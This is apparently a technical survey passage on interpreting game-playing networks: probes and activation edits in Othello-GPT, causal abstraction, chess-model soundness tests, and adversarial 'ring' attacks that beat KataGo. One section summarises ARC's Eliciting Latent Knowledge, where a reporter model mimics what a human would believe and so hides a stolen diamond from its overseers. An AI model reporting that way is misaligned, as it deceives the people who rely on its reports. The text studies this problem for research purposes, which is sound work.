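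The search produces a best line of play and many worse ones. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and that the positions in the best line extend further along it than those in a worse line. They look for the vector $v$ with the smallest total of absolute values that meets this condition:

$$\min_v \sum_i |v_i| \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

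Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations after $t$ moves of the better and the worse line, and $T$ is the length of the lines. A vector of zeros would meet the condition as written, so in practice the difference has to be at least some positive margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and the activations of two pairs of positions differ by (2, 1) and (2, -1). The solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$, which gives no weight to the second activation, because it is higher for the better line in one pair and for the worse line in the other.

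A good plan can also work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers reverse the inequality for these cases. They also compare the best line with worse ones that branch off after different numbers of moves, and ignore pairs whose search scores are about equal.

Researchers chose which layers to examine by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. In two late layers, the activations for AlphaZero's positions spanned more independent directions, which suggested that these layers might represent something that human games lack.

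Each candidate concept then had to pass two tests:

1. To test whether it was teachable, the researchers trained another AI system on positions that illustrate the concept. The system had to get better at playing such positions.
2. To test whether it was novel, they checked that the vector contained information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games.

The final product is a set of chess puzzles for each concept. In one puzzle, White is attacking Black's king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to move its pieces to the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any short label oversimplifies it. A programmer couldn't easily turn such a concept into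 an evaluation term, because its only precise definition is a vector in AlphaZero's activations.

In the final test, four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were then tested again. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching, and that their comments showed an understanding of the plans behind them.

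This suggests that strong players can learn something useful from the puzzles, but a test with four people can't show much about how well the method works in general. The players' scores might have improved because they got used to AlphaZero's style, whether or not they learned the particular concepts. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without the concept vectors could help separate these explanations. The novelty test is also limited, since a concept missing from a sample of grandmasters' games may still be known to some players.

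## Testing a translation by editing the network's board

A probe translates only from a network's activations to a board. A programmer can also change a variable in a program and see what happens, so a full translation between program and network must cover edits too. Corresponding edits to both should lead to the same moves, and Li and colleagues tested this for single discs. The theory of causal abstraction uses such experiments to define what it means for a network to implement a program.

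### Causal abstraction on one square

Consider two Othello games of one move each. In one, Black opens on d3, which turns d4 black. In the other, Black opens on f5, which turns over e5 and leaves d4 white. White moves next in both games, so d4 is "yours" in the first and "mine" in the second. A program can copy the contents of d4, and nothing else, from the f5 game to the d3 game:

| Board | d4 | White's legal moves |
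|---|---|---|
| After d3 | yours | c3, c5, e3 |
| After f5 | mine | d6, f4, f6 |
| After d3, with d4 copied from the f5 game | mine | c5, d2, d6, e3, f4 |

This is an interchange intervention, in which a variable in one run (the base) takes the value it had in another run (the source). In the network, a researcher does this by activation patching, copying only the part of the activation vector that supposedly represents d4 from the f5 run to the d3 run. The network passes if it predicts the five moves in the last row, a set that differs from the legal moves in either game.

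Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general condition as an equation. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the program and $i$ an edit to the network. The translation has two parts, $\omega$, which turns an edit to the network into an edit to the program, and $\tau$, which turns the network's state into the program's state. The program is an abstraction of the network if, for every edit that $\omega$ covers,

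$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

In a diagram, both routes from the top left to the bottom right must give the same result:

```
edit to the network  ---- run the network ---->  network's state
        |                                              |
  translate (omega)                             translate (tau)
        |                                              |
        v                                              v
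edit to the program  ---- run the program ---->  program's state
```

Researchers usually compare only the outputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching outputs don't establish where in the network each program variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each program variable its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups.

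The entries of an activation vector seldom form suitable groups, because each entry helps represent many facts. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. They found no set of individual neurons that acted as the variable "the first pair matches", but they did find that variable after rotating the layer's activation space.

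Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. In effect, it looks for a subspace (one or more directions) to swap between runs:

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + P\,(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. For example, suppose the subspace for d4 is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the base vector is (3, 1) and the source vector is (1, -4). Their readings along the direction are 2.6 and -2.6 respectively. The swap subtracts 5.2 times the direction from the base, which gives (-0.12, -3.16). The base's new reading is -2.6, the same as the source's, and its reading at right angles to the direction is still 1.8.

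The search makes this swap for many pairs of inputs, compares the network's output with the program's output after the same swap, and adjusts the subspace by gradient descent. The network's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on new pairs that give matching outputs.

A linear probe is trained on labelled boards, so editing the network along the probe's directions tests it independently. Alignment search is trained on the results of edits, so a high score on new pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, especially if those pairs closely resemble the training pairs.

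### Boards that probes can read but edits can't change

An accurate probe doesn't guarantee a successful edit, even in the standard Othello network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* trained linear probes on each layer of an eight-layer network and then edited one layer at a time. The probes' accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth, and stayed there.

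For each edit, the researchers chose two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on move B, changed its activations so that the probe would decode the board after move A, and checked whether the output now resembled the network's output for move A. Across 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no apparent effect, although the probes were as accurate there as in any other layer.

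The network has probably already used the board by then, so changing what remains in the residual stream no longer affects the predicted moves.

Smaller networks showed the same gap between reading the board and editing it. A network with one layer and one attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could read much of the board from one-layer networks, but editing that board did not change the moves as intended. This makes sense if the edit comes after the only layer, because no later layer could use it. A four-layer network with one head per layer behaved much like the eight-layer one.

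How much a network uses a readable representation can also vary between inputs. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave language models a random walk through a grid of words and asked which word lay two steps to the right of another. Worked examples from other grids improved the answers. Probes recovered the grid equally well with or without the examples, but removing the directions the probes used harmed the answers more when the examples were present.

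### Othello with simpler rules

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested whether the rules of a game affect how editable the network's board is. They trained a separate network for each rule set, all with the same eight-layer design, whereas *MetaOthello* had trained single networks on several rule sets at once. In the first of their three variants, a player may place a disc next to any of their own discs, and captures still turn discs over. The second has the same placement rule but no captures. The third differs from Othello only in that discs are never turned over.

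They compared three ways of editing the activation vector $z$ to match a target board $s^*$:

1. Pseudoinverse injection uses a linear probe with weights $W$ and constants $b$. It makes the smallest change that moves the probe's reading to the target, multiplied by a step size $\alpha$: $z^* = z + \alpha W^{+}(s^* - Wz - b)$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$.
2. Gradient steering follows Li and colleagues' method, with a nonlinear probe and 100 small steps.
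3. The inverse map doesn't use a probe. It is a small network, $g$, that learns to predict the activation vector from the board, using about 1.2 million examples. To make an edit, the researchers replace the whole vector with $z^* = g(s^*)$ at one layer.

None of the three methods trains on the moves that an edit should produce. The inverse map also discards the whole old vector, including any information about the move list that the board doesn't determine. If edits made with this map work, the later layers need little beyond the board.

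Each of the 1,000 test cases changed the colour of one disc after 20 moves. The Edit Index covers only the squares where the change makes a move legal or illegal. If $d_{\text{new}}$ is the prediction's distance from the correct output for the edited board, and $d_{\text{old}}$ its distance from the correct output for the original board, then

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}$$

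The index runs from -1, when the prediction matches the original board's moves, to +1, when it matches the edited board's moves. At +0.8, the prediction is nine times as close to the edited board's moves as to the original's. Edit Fidelity measures how much the edit reduces the error over all squares, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for a perfect result. Brodjian and colleagues count an editor as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its Edit Fidelity is at least 0.25.

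The table gives the index of each editor at its best setting, with the fidelity in brackets. Probe skill compares the nonlinear probe with a baseline that always guesses each square's most common contents. It is the share of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids, which makes it a stricter measure than accuracy.

| Rules | Probe skill | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
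| Standard Othello | 0.976 | +0.82 (0.70) | +0.83 (0.72) | +0.81 (0.62) |
| Adjacent placement, captures | 0.970 | +0.35 (0.17) | -0.06 (0.21) | +0.66 (0.49) |
| Adjacent placement, no captures | 0.990 | -0.23 (0.19) | -0.96 (-0.01) | -0.03 (0.26) |
| Standard placement, no captures | 1.000 | -0.95 (0.00) | -0.97 (-0.01) | -0.93 (-0.01) |

All three editors work on standard Othello. Without captures, none of them meets the criterion, although the probes are at their most accurate.

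The last row is the easiest to explain. With standard placement and no captures, every game fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. A probe can recover the whole board from the occupied squares and the player to move, and it scored 1.000 even on an untrained network. Training does not require the network to represent colour separately, because the training games never include a disc of the "wrong" colour or the moves it would make legal.

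With adjacent placement and no captures, colours affect which moves are legal, but discs never change colour. A linear probe could therefore read the board directly from the list of moves with a skill of 0.988, the same as on the trained network, so its accuracy on the network is not evidence that the network computed anything.

This network can still be edited in some cases, however. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map only to positions after 20 moves, it changed single discs with an index of +0.86. This narrower map also worked a few moves earlier or later, but only when the same player was to move. The general map also worked, with an index of +0.88, when the researchers changed two discs of opposite colours and the resulting board could occur in a real game. The network apparently represents the colours in a form that varies with the turn or the stage of the game, so one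 translation doesn't fit every position.

In standard Othello, more than half of the edited boards can't occur in any game, but the editors worked about as well on those as on the rest, so unreachable boards don't explain the failures in general.

### Where the standard board can be edited

The next table shows results for the inverse map in the standard Othello network. In each column, the new vector is written after a different layer.

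| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe skill | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Edit Index | -0.20 | -0.03 | +0.26 | +0.57 | +0.81 | +0.39 | +0.22 | +0.16 |
| Edit Fidelity | -0.99 | -0.64 | -0.14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | -0.21 | -1.03 | -2.08 |

The edit succeeds only after the fourth and fifth layers. Everywhere else its fidelity is negative, so the prediction is worse than with no edit. Brodjian and colleagues also wrote in the vector for the unedited board, which should ideally change nothing. This left the prediction nearly intact after the fourth and fifth layers and damaged it elsewhere.

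They interpret the middle of the network as a bottleneck. Earlier layers are still computing the board from the moves, so they can undo or corrupt a board inserted too early. Later layers have added information about legal moves that the inverse map doesn't supply accurately enough.

A separate experiment supports this account. The researchers stopped the last two layers from attending to earlier moves, and the network's prediction error rose by only 0.013, from about 2.03. Blocking this attention from the sixth layer onwards raised the error by 0.076, and blocking it from the fifth layer or earlier raised it by more than 0.258. The network has therefore collected nearly all the information it uses from the move list by the end of the fifth layer. This agrees with the earlier study, in which edits to the last two layers failed.

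### An edit that works without a matching variable

Brodjian and colleagues ran the same tests on Rayworld, a simulation of two discs moving at constant speed across a flat area. The network receives each moment as a row of 128 brightness values, one for each ray from a fixed observer, and predicts the next row. The simulator stores eight numbers, which give the position and velocity of each disc. An edit moves one disc to a different position.

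Both probe-based editors failed, with indices of -0.10 and -0.16, although the nonlinear probe could recover the eight numbers with a skill of 0.97. The pseudoinverse edit could make the linear probe output exactly the new position, but the predicted row hardly changed. The inverse map succeeded, with an index of +0.59 and a fidelity of 0.66.

This success doesn't show that the network stores positions. When the researchers passed activations from the middle layers straight to the output layer, a rough version of the next row appeared after the third layer and most of it after the fifth. They conclude that the network builds a picture of the next row without first computing the discs' positions, and that the inverse map succeeds by supplying an approximate picture. If so, the map itself partly converts positions into brightness values. A translation can therefore let a user control the simulator's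 variables even if the network has no such variables.

An edit to a program also lasts, because the program computes the next position from the changed one. An edit to a transformer may not last, because the transformer uses its earlier inputs again at every step. In a test on 32 Rayworld cases, one edit gave an index of +0.61 for the next row and -0.63 for the row after that, since the earlier rows still showed the disc on its old path. Brodjian and colleagues made edits last by generating a new history to match each edit, which they could do because Rayworld's motion is easy to run backwards. This is harder in Othello, since many games can lead to the same board and some edited boards cannot arise in any game.

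### Causal states

Brodjian and colleagues explain the differences between environments with a concept from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible prediction. In Othello with random legal moves, two move orders that reach the same board with the same player to move have the same causal state. Different boards can also share a causal state. For example, all final boards share one because no moves remain to predict.

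A simulator's state always contains enough information for the best prediction, but it may contain more than necessary. Training rewards a network only for predicting well, so it does not encourage the network to keep the extra information. In the checkerboard variant, a network that represents which squares are occupied does not also need the disc colours to predict well.

The theory suggests that making a network's state predict more would make it more like the simulator's. The researchers trained a version of Rayworld with eight rays in which the viewpoint changes with every row. The network had to compute its activations before receiving the next viewpoint, so the activations had to work for any viewpoint. The pseudoinverse index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 and the gradient index from -0.07 to +0.42, and both editors met the criterion. When the network could access the whole history after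 receiving the viewpoint, the improvement disappeared, as the theory predicts. With 128 rays the gains were smaller, and neither editor met the criterion.

For Othello, the account remains a hypothesis. It fits the checkerboard variant well, but not the variant with adjacent placement and no captures, where prediction requires colours and most edits still fail. The causal state determines what information a network must keep, but not what form that information takes or whether one simple edit can change it. All the experiments also used the same network design.

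### How complex the translation may be

If a translation may be as complicated as the researcher likes, the causal abstraction test becomes too easy to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some translation will match a network to any algorithm that solves the same task. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all texts or all Othello games can;
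- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- at every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

In outline, the proof relies on each input having its own activation vector. A sufficiently complex map can therefore identify the input from the vector and calculate any variable of the algorithm. After a swap, the map can calculate the algorithm's new answer and produce an activation vector that makes the network output it. The map does all the algorithm's computation, and the network's later layers only have to output the answer.

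Experiments suggest that such maps exist in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and asked for the recipient's name. Using flexible nonlinear maps, they matched an algorithm for this task to networks with random weights, at 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They also matched it to small trained networks that can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained network that could do the task.

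Sutter and colleagues say the proof shows that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. When they tested the maps on names that hadn't appeared in training, accuracy was low. If a translation works only on familiar inputs, its success may come from the map rather than from the network.

Geiger and colleagues also treat new cases as the main test, although they accept the proof. They think a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some translation matches to it. But they also think a good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, and that a contrived translation is unlikely to help. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

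Allowing only linear maps rules out the most contrived translations, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. A linear translation can also still be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that only records a fact and one that controls the output.

For an Othello version of their argument, suppose one number in the activations is 3 if Black opened on d3 and -3 if not, and another is 1 if the disc on g7 is "mine" and -1 if it is "yours". Later layers use only the second number. Two games both have an opponent's disc on g7, but only the first began with d3, so their vectors are (3, -1) and (-3, -1). Replacing the second game's component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with the first game's adds (3, 3) to the second vector, which gives (0, 2). The network now treats g7 as "mine",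 although it was "yours" in both games. The swap itself created this connection between the opening and g7, so the result is misleading evidence that the opening controls g7.

Distributed alignment search found such false variables in language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. These tests used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

These objections apply less to the standard Othello edits. The researchers fitted their probes and inverse maps to ordinary positions, not to the results of edits, so they did not train the maps to produce the right moves. The edits also worked on boards that no game can reach. The inverse map is nonlinear, but the two probe-based editors reached the same index, and one of them used only a linear probe.

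### A network whose correct translation is known

A researcher studying a trained network can't check a method by looking up the correct translation. *Tracr* (David Lindner, János Kramár and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward blocks. The compiler assigns each variable its own part of the residual stream, so the researcher knows where each one is stored.

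One of their example programs calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the symbols so far are `x`. For the text `xacx`, the variables are:

| Symbol | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A feed-forward block writes `is_x` to one entry of the vector at each position, and an attention head in the next layer averages that entry over the positions so far. We therefore know which entry to edit. Changing `is_x` from 0 to 1 at the second position should change the last fraction from 1/2 to 3/4 in both the program and the network.

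The example also shows how a wrong translation can pass the test. One such translation is a program that counts the `x` symbols and divides by the number of positions. The compiled network never calculates a count, but a nonlinear map can produce one by multiplying the fraction by the position. For the fourth position, it turns 1/2 into 2. If the researcher swaps in a count of 3 from another text, the map converts it back to 3/4, which is what the counting program would output. A linear map couldn't do this for texts of different lengths, but it could if every test used the fourth position, because the count would always be four times the fraction.

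Compiled networks are useful for testing whether a method detects the right variables and rejects ones that aren't there. They are easier to analyse than trained networks because each variable has its own place. Lindner and colleagues also trained a step that compresses compiled networks into fewer dimensions, so that variables have to overlap. Success on a compiled network still doesn't guarantee success on Othello-GPT, which has no known source program to compare with the result.

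### Translators that learn the labeller's answers

Even a simple translation can be wrong if the labels used to fit it are systematically wrong. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. People train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the first system's activations, but they can only provide training answers for cases they understand.

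Two different reporters would fit those answers. The direct translator finds what the first system represents about the diamond and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe. They agree whenever people judge correctly, but if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is there.

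The same thing could happen with an Othello probe. Suppose people label the boards by hand and always overlook captures of five or more discs. If no such capture occurs in the labelled games, a probe for the network's board and a probe for the labellers' mistaken board fit the data equally well. Their outputs differ once a long capture occurs, but high accuracy on more games without such captures wouldn't show which probe the researcher has.

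Choosing the simpler translator doesn't reliably solve this. ARC's report argues that penalising complexity can favour the human simulator. If the first system's concepts are very different from people's, a direct translation could be more complicated than a model of what a person would conclude.

Researchers avoid the problem in Othello because a program can compute the correct board, even after long captures, and can list the legal moves after any edit. In ARC's example, people have no such program for the vault, and they most need the reporter in the cases they can't label correctly themselves.

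## How exact the learned representation is

A network can score highly on average without tracking the board exactly, because its errors may cluster in positions that test games rarely contain.

### Counting move sequences

Programmers check a chess program's move generator with perft, short for "performance test", which counts every legal sequence of moves of a given length. White has 20 possible first moves, 16 with pawns and four with knights, and Black has 20 replies to each. That makes 400 sequences of two moves, and there are 8,902 of three. The programmer compares the program's totals with published ones. A single missing or illegal move in the generator usually makes the totals differ.

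Counting only short move sequences misses some mistakes. From the starting position, an en passant capture can't occur before the fifth move (e4, a6, e5, d5, exd6, counting each player's moves separately), and castling can't occur before the seventh. Programmers therefore count longer sequences and also start from positions that involve the rarer rules. A correct total doesn't prove that the program is correct, since two errors could cancel out. But the same few routines handle every position, so a bug in them tends to show up quickly.

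Perft checks that every generated move is legal and that no legal move is missing. A network gives every move a probability, so a researcher has to decide which moves count as generated. The usual test, which Li and colleagues applied to Othello-GPT, checks only whether the most probable move is legal. Small error rates add up over a game. If 99.85% of a network's moves are legal and its errors are independent, the chance that a 70-move game has no illegal moves is $0.9985^{70}$, or about 90%.

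A model can also do well on this test without representing the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 squares, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that ignores all earlier moves and gives each column a probability of 1/7 would predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because every move is legal until a column fills up.

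### Two routes to the same board

In chess, 1. d4 d5 2. c4 and 1. c4 d5 2. d4 lead to the same board. A program stores the same board state after either sequence, so it generates the same moves from then on. Vafa and colleagues use a network's outputs, without probes, to test whether its predictions also depend only on the board.

Their compression test takes two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The network generates 30 continuations of the first list, using only moves to which it gives a probability above 1%. The researchers then check whether it also gives each of these moves more than 1% when the continuation follows the second list. The pair passes only if every move in every continuation stays above 1%.

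The distinction test takes two lists of moves that lead to different boards. Some continuations are legal on the first board but not on the second. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts only after the first list. Of all the continuations that the network accepts only after the first list, precision is the share that are legal only on the first board.

The continuations have to be long enough to expose differences. In a related experiment with taxi routes through Manhattan, a network trained on random routes got a perfect compression score when the researchers compared only the next turn. With longer continuations, the score fell to 0.50.

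For Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained on random and championship games:

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games behaves almost like a program. The championship network fails the compression test completely, but the 1% threshold may exaggerate this failure. A pair fails if a move has a probability of 1.1% after one list and 0.9% after the other, and each pair has hundreds of chances to fail this way. Strong players also rarely make bad moves, so a network trained on their games may give bad legal moves less than 1%, which lowers its recall even if it tracks the board correctly.

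In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on the threshold, each network played its most probable move, but the researchers sometimes replaced that move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both networks played only legal games. When each move had a 1% chance of replacement, 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal, and with a 10% chance, 5% did. For the network trained on random games, the figure never fell below 97%.

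If each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one replacement. Roughly three-quarters of the championship network's games with a replacement therefore went wrong. Its predictions seem reliable mainly in positions like those that strong players reach.

### Opponents that provoke illegal moves

A network is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that doesn't end the game. This is a weaker requirement than perft's, because the network doesn't have to find every legal move. A single illegal choice after such a sequence proves that the network isn't sound.

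In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity searched for counterexamples in 24 chess networks, one for each combination of six game collections and four training methods. One method taught the network to predict the next move, and another taught it to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves. The other two repeated these methods but also trained a linear probe for the board together with the network. No training game was longer than 150 moves.

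The researchers then had each network play Black against an opponent that makes only legal moves but chooses them to cause errors. For each possible move, the opponent looks up the probabilities that the network would give to its replies. It then plays the move after which some illegal reply is most probable:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\ \max_{b\ \text{illegal}}\ M(b \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ is the game so far, and $M(b \mid s, a)$ is the probability the network assigns to the reply $b$ after White plays $a$. The network answers with its most probable move. The opponent succeeds if this move is illegal or if the network wrongly predicts that the game is over. Each network played 1,000 games, starting from different ten-move openings taken from its own training data.

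This opponent succeeded in 97% to 100% of games against the 12 networks trained on random games. The table shows results for a variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, against networks trained without a probe.

| Training games | Legal in test games (next-move training) | Error provoked (next-move training) | Legal in test games (all-legal-moves training) | Error provoked (all-legal-moves training) |
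|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.4% | 99.85% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 99.77% | 64.4% | 99.91% | 98.5% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85% | 48.1% | 99.98% | 95.1% |

None of the networks is sound. Even the network with the highest score on test games, 99.98%, made an error in 95.1% of its games against this opponent. More training data helped against weaker opponents. When White moved at random, networks trained to predict the next move made an error in 95.4% of games after training on 500,000 random games and in 67.3% after training on 10 million.

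Some errors are wrong predictions that the game is over, rather than illegal moves. When the next-move network trained on 10 million random games played against the first version of the opponent, about half of the games ended this way. A hand-written program can detect checkmate exactly, by finding that the king is in check and no legal move remains.

The two next-move networks trained on Stockfish and Lichess games look more robust than the others, but for the Lichess network this depends on familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity replaced the openings from its training data with random legal moves and used the first version of the opponent:

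| Opening | Error provoked by the chosen moves | Error against random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | just under 40% | 10.7% |
| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 49.5% |

They suggest that a network trained on good games puts most of its probability on a few good moves, which keep the game close to its training data. Random openings remove this protection, much as the replaced moves did for the championship Othello network.

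Games longer than those in training cause another kind of failure. Many networks trained on large collections, especially those trained to predict all legal moves, suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves. When White moved at random, the Lichess network trained this way lasted an average of 132 moves after the opening, so many of its errors probably came near or beyond the 150-move limit.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the networks don't use an abstract board that works for games of any length. But their GPT-2 networks learn a separate vector for each place in the input, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. These untrained vectors could cause errors in longer games even if the network otherwise tracks the board well. They can't explain all the errors, however. The researchers also trained 24 LLaMA networks, which encode places differently, and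 these made most of their errors before move 150.

### Whether the networks use the board that probes find

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether errors in the decoded board lead to illegal moves. They used linear probes to decode the board from each network's last layer, and built an opponent that chooses the legal move that makes the decoded board most wrong. This opponent did cause probe errors, but it was often worse than random play at provoking illegal moves. Against the next-move network trained on 10 million random games, it provoked an illegal move in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for random play.

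If the network chose its moves from the board that the probe decodes, its illegal moves should usually be legal on that mistaken board. When this opponent played the same network, only 14% of the illegal moves it provoked were legal on the decoded board.

Training a probe together with the network gave similar evidence. On the 10 million random games, it raised the probe's accuracy per square from 95.5% to 100.0%, after rounding, so the network's last layer contained an almost perfect board on ordinary test games. But the network was no more reliable, as the opponent that looks for illegal replies succeeded in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without this training.

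The researchers also calculated which small change to the last layer's vector would most affect the probe's error, and which would most affect the error in the predicted move. The two directions were almost at right angles on average, with a cosine similarity between 0 and 0.034. The average could be near zero even if the directions were closely aligned in some positions and nearly opposite in others, so this is weaker evidence than the other results.

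Together, the experiments are good evidence that the predicted moves depend little on the board in the last layer. This need not conflict with the successful edits to Othello-GPT, or with Karvonen's report that edits to Chess-GPT's board changed its moves, because no later layer could use a board stored in the last one. Edits to Othello-GPT's last layers also fail.

The chess networks may therefore use a board in their middle layers and keep only an unused copy in the last layer. Training a probe there could improve that copy without improving the board the network uses. This explanation is untested in these networks because Balogh and Jelasity didn't probe earlier layers or edit any activations. To test it, researchers could repeat both experiments with probes on the middle layers, then correct a wrongly decoded square and see whether the illegal move disappears.

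### Connected groups in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A program can find a group exactly by starting from one stone and repeatedly adding neighbouring stones of the same colour. It marks each stone it visits, so it counts each one only once, even if the group forms a ring.

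KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Hand-written code tracks the board and removes captured stones, so the network always receives the correct stones. The code also marks stones whose groups have one, two or three liberties, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a common forced sequence, according to the list of inputs that KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave in 2019. No input identifies which stones belong to the same group. The network also has to estimate whether a group with more than three liberties can survive, which usually depends on many future moves.

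In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the adversary, to beat KataGo by playing against it. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A beginner could have saved the ring, and the adversary loses to human amateurs.

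More search reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to play well above the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Search can correct the network if it reaches the capture, because hand-written code then removes the stones. But the network's evaluations also guide the search, so the search may not explore the right line in time. In five positions where KataGo had one last chance to win, it chose a losing move even after searching a billion positions.

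Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. In each pair, the change broke the ring but left the liberties, the best moves and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently, which is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. The activations in a few parts of layer 26 also changed sharply when the researchers broke the ring, but barely changed when they moved a stone in a ring that was already broken. They didn't edit these activations, so it isn't clear whether this part of the network causes the mistake.

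KataGo's developer proposed that the network has learned a local method for judging groups that doesn't extend to large ones. A comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* adds that large rings need a more complex method and matter in fewer than 0.1% of games. The network therefore gains little from learning that method. Small rings cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover them.

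A ring of stones could cause an error if the network counts eyes by a simple local method. A group is safe if it has two eyes, which are separate empty spaces that the opponent can't fill. In each layer, a signal that there is an eye would spread from each stone to its neighbours. In a chain with two ends, the signal would stop at the ends. In a ring, it would travel all the way round and arrive from the other side, where the network could count it as a second eye. Nobody has traced such a calculation in KataGo, so this is only one possible form of the error.

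KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In each case, they trained a new adversary that used rings:

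| Defence | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training from hand-made ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

After the training rounds, the network could beat the adversaries it had already played, but not new versions of the same attack. These versions differ mainly in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, and humans find them all about equally easy to counter. The network seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring rather than to recognise rings in general.

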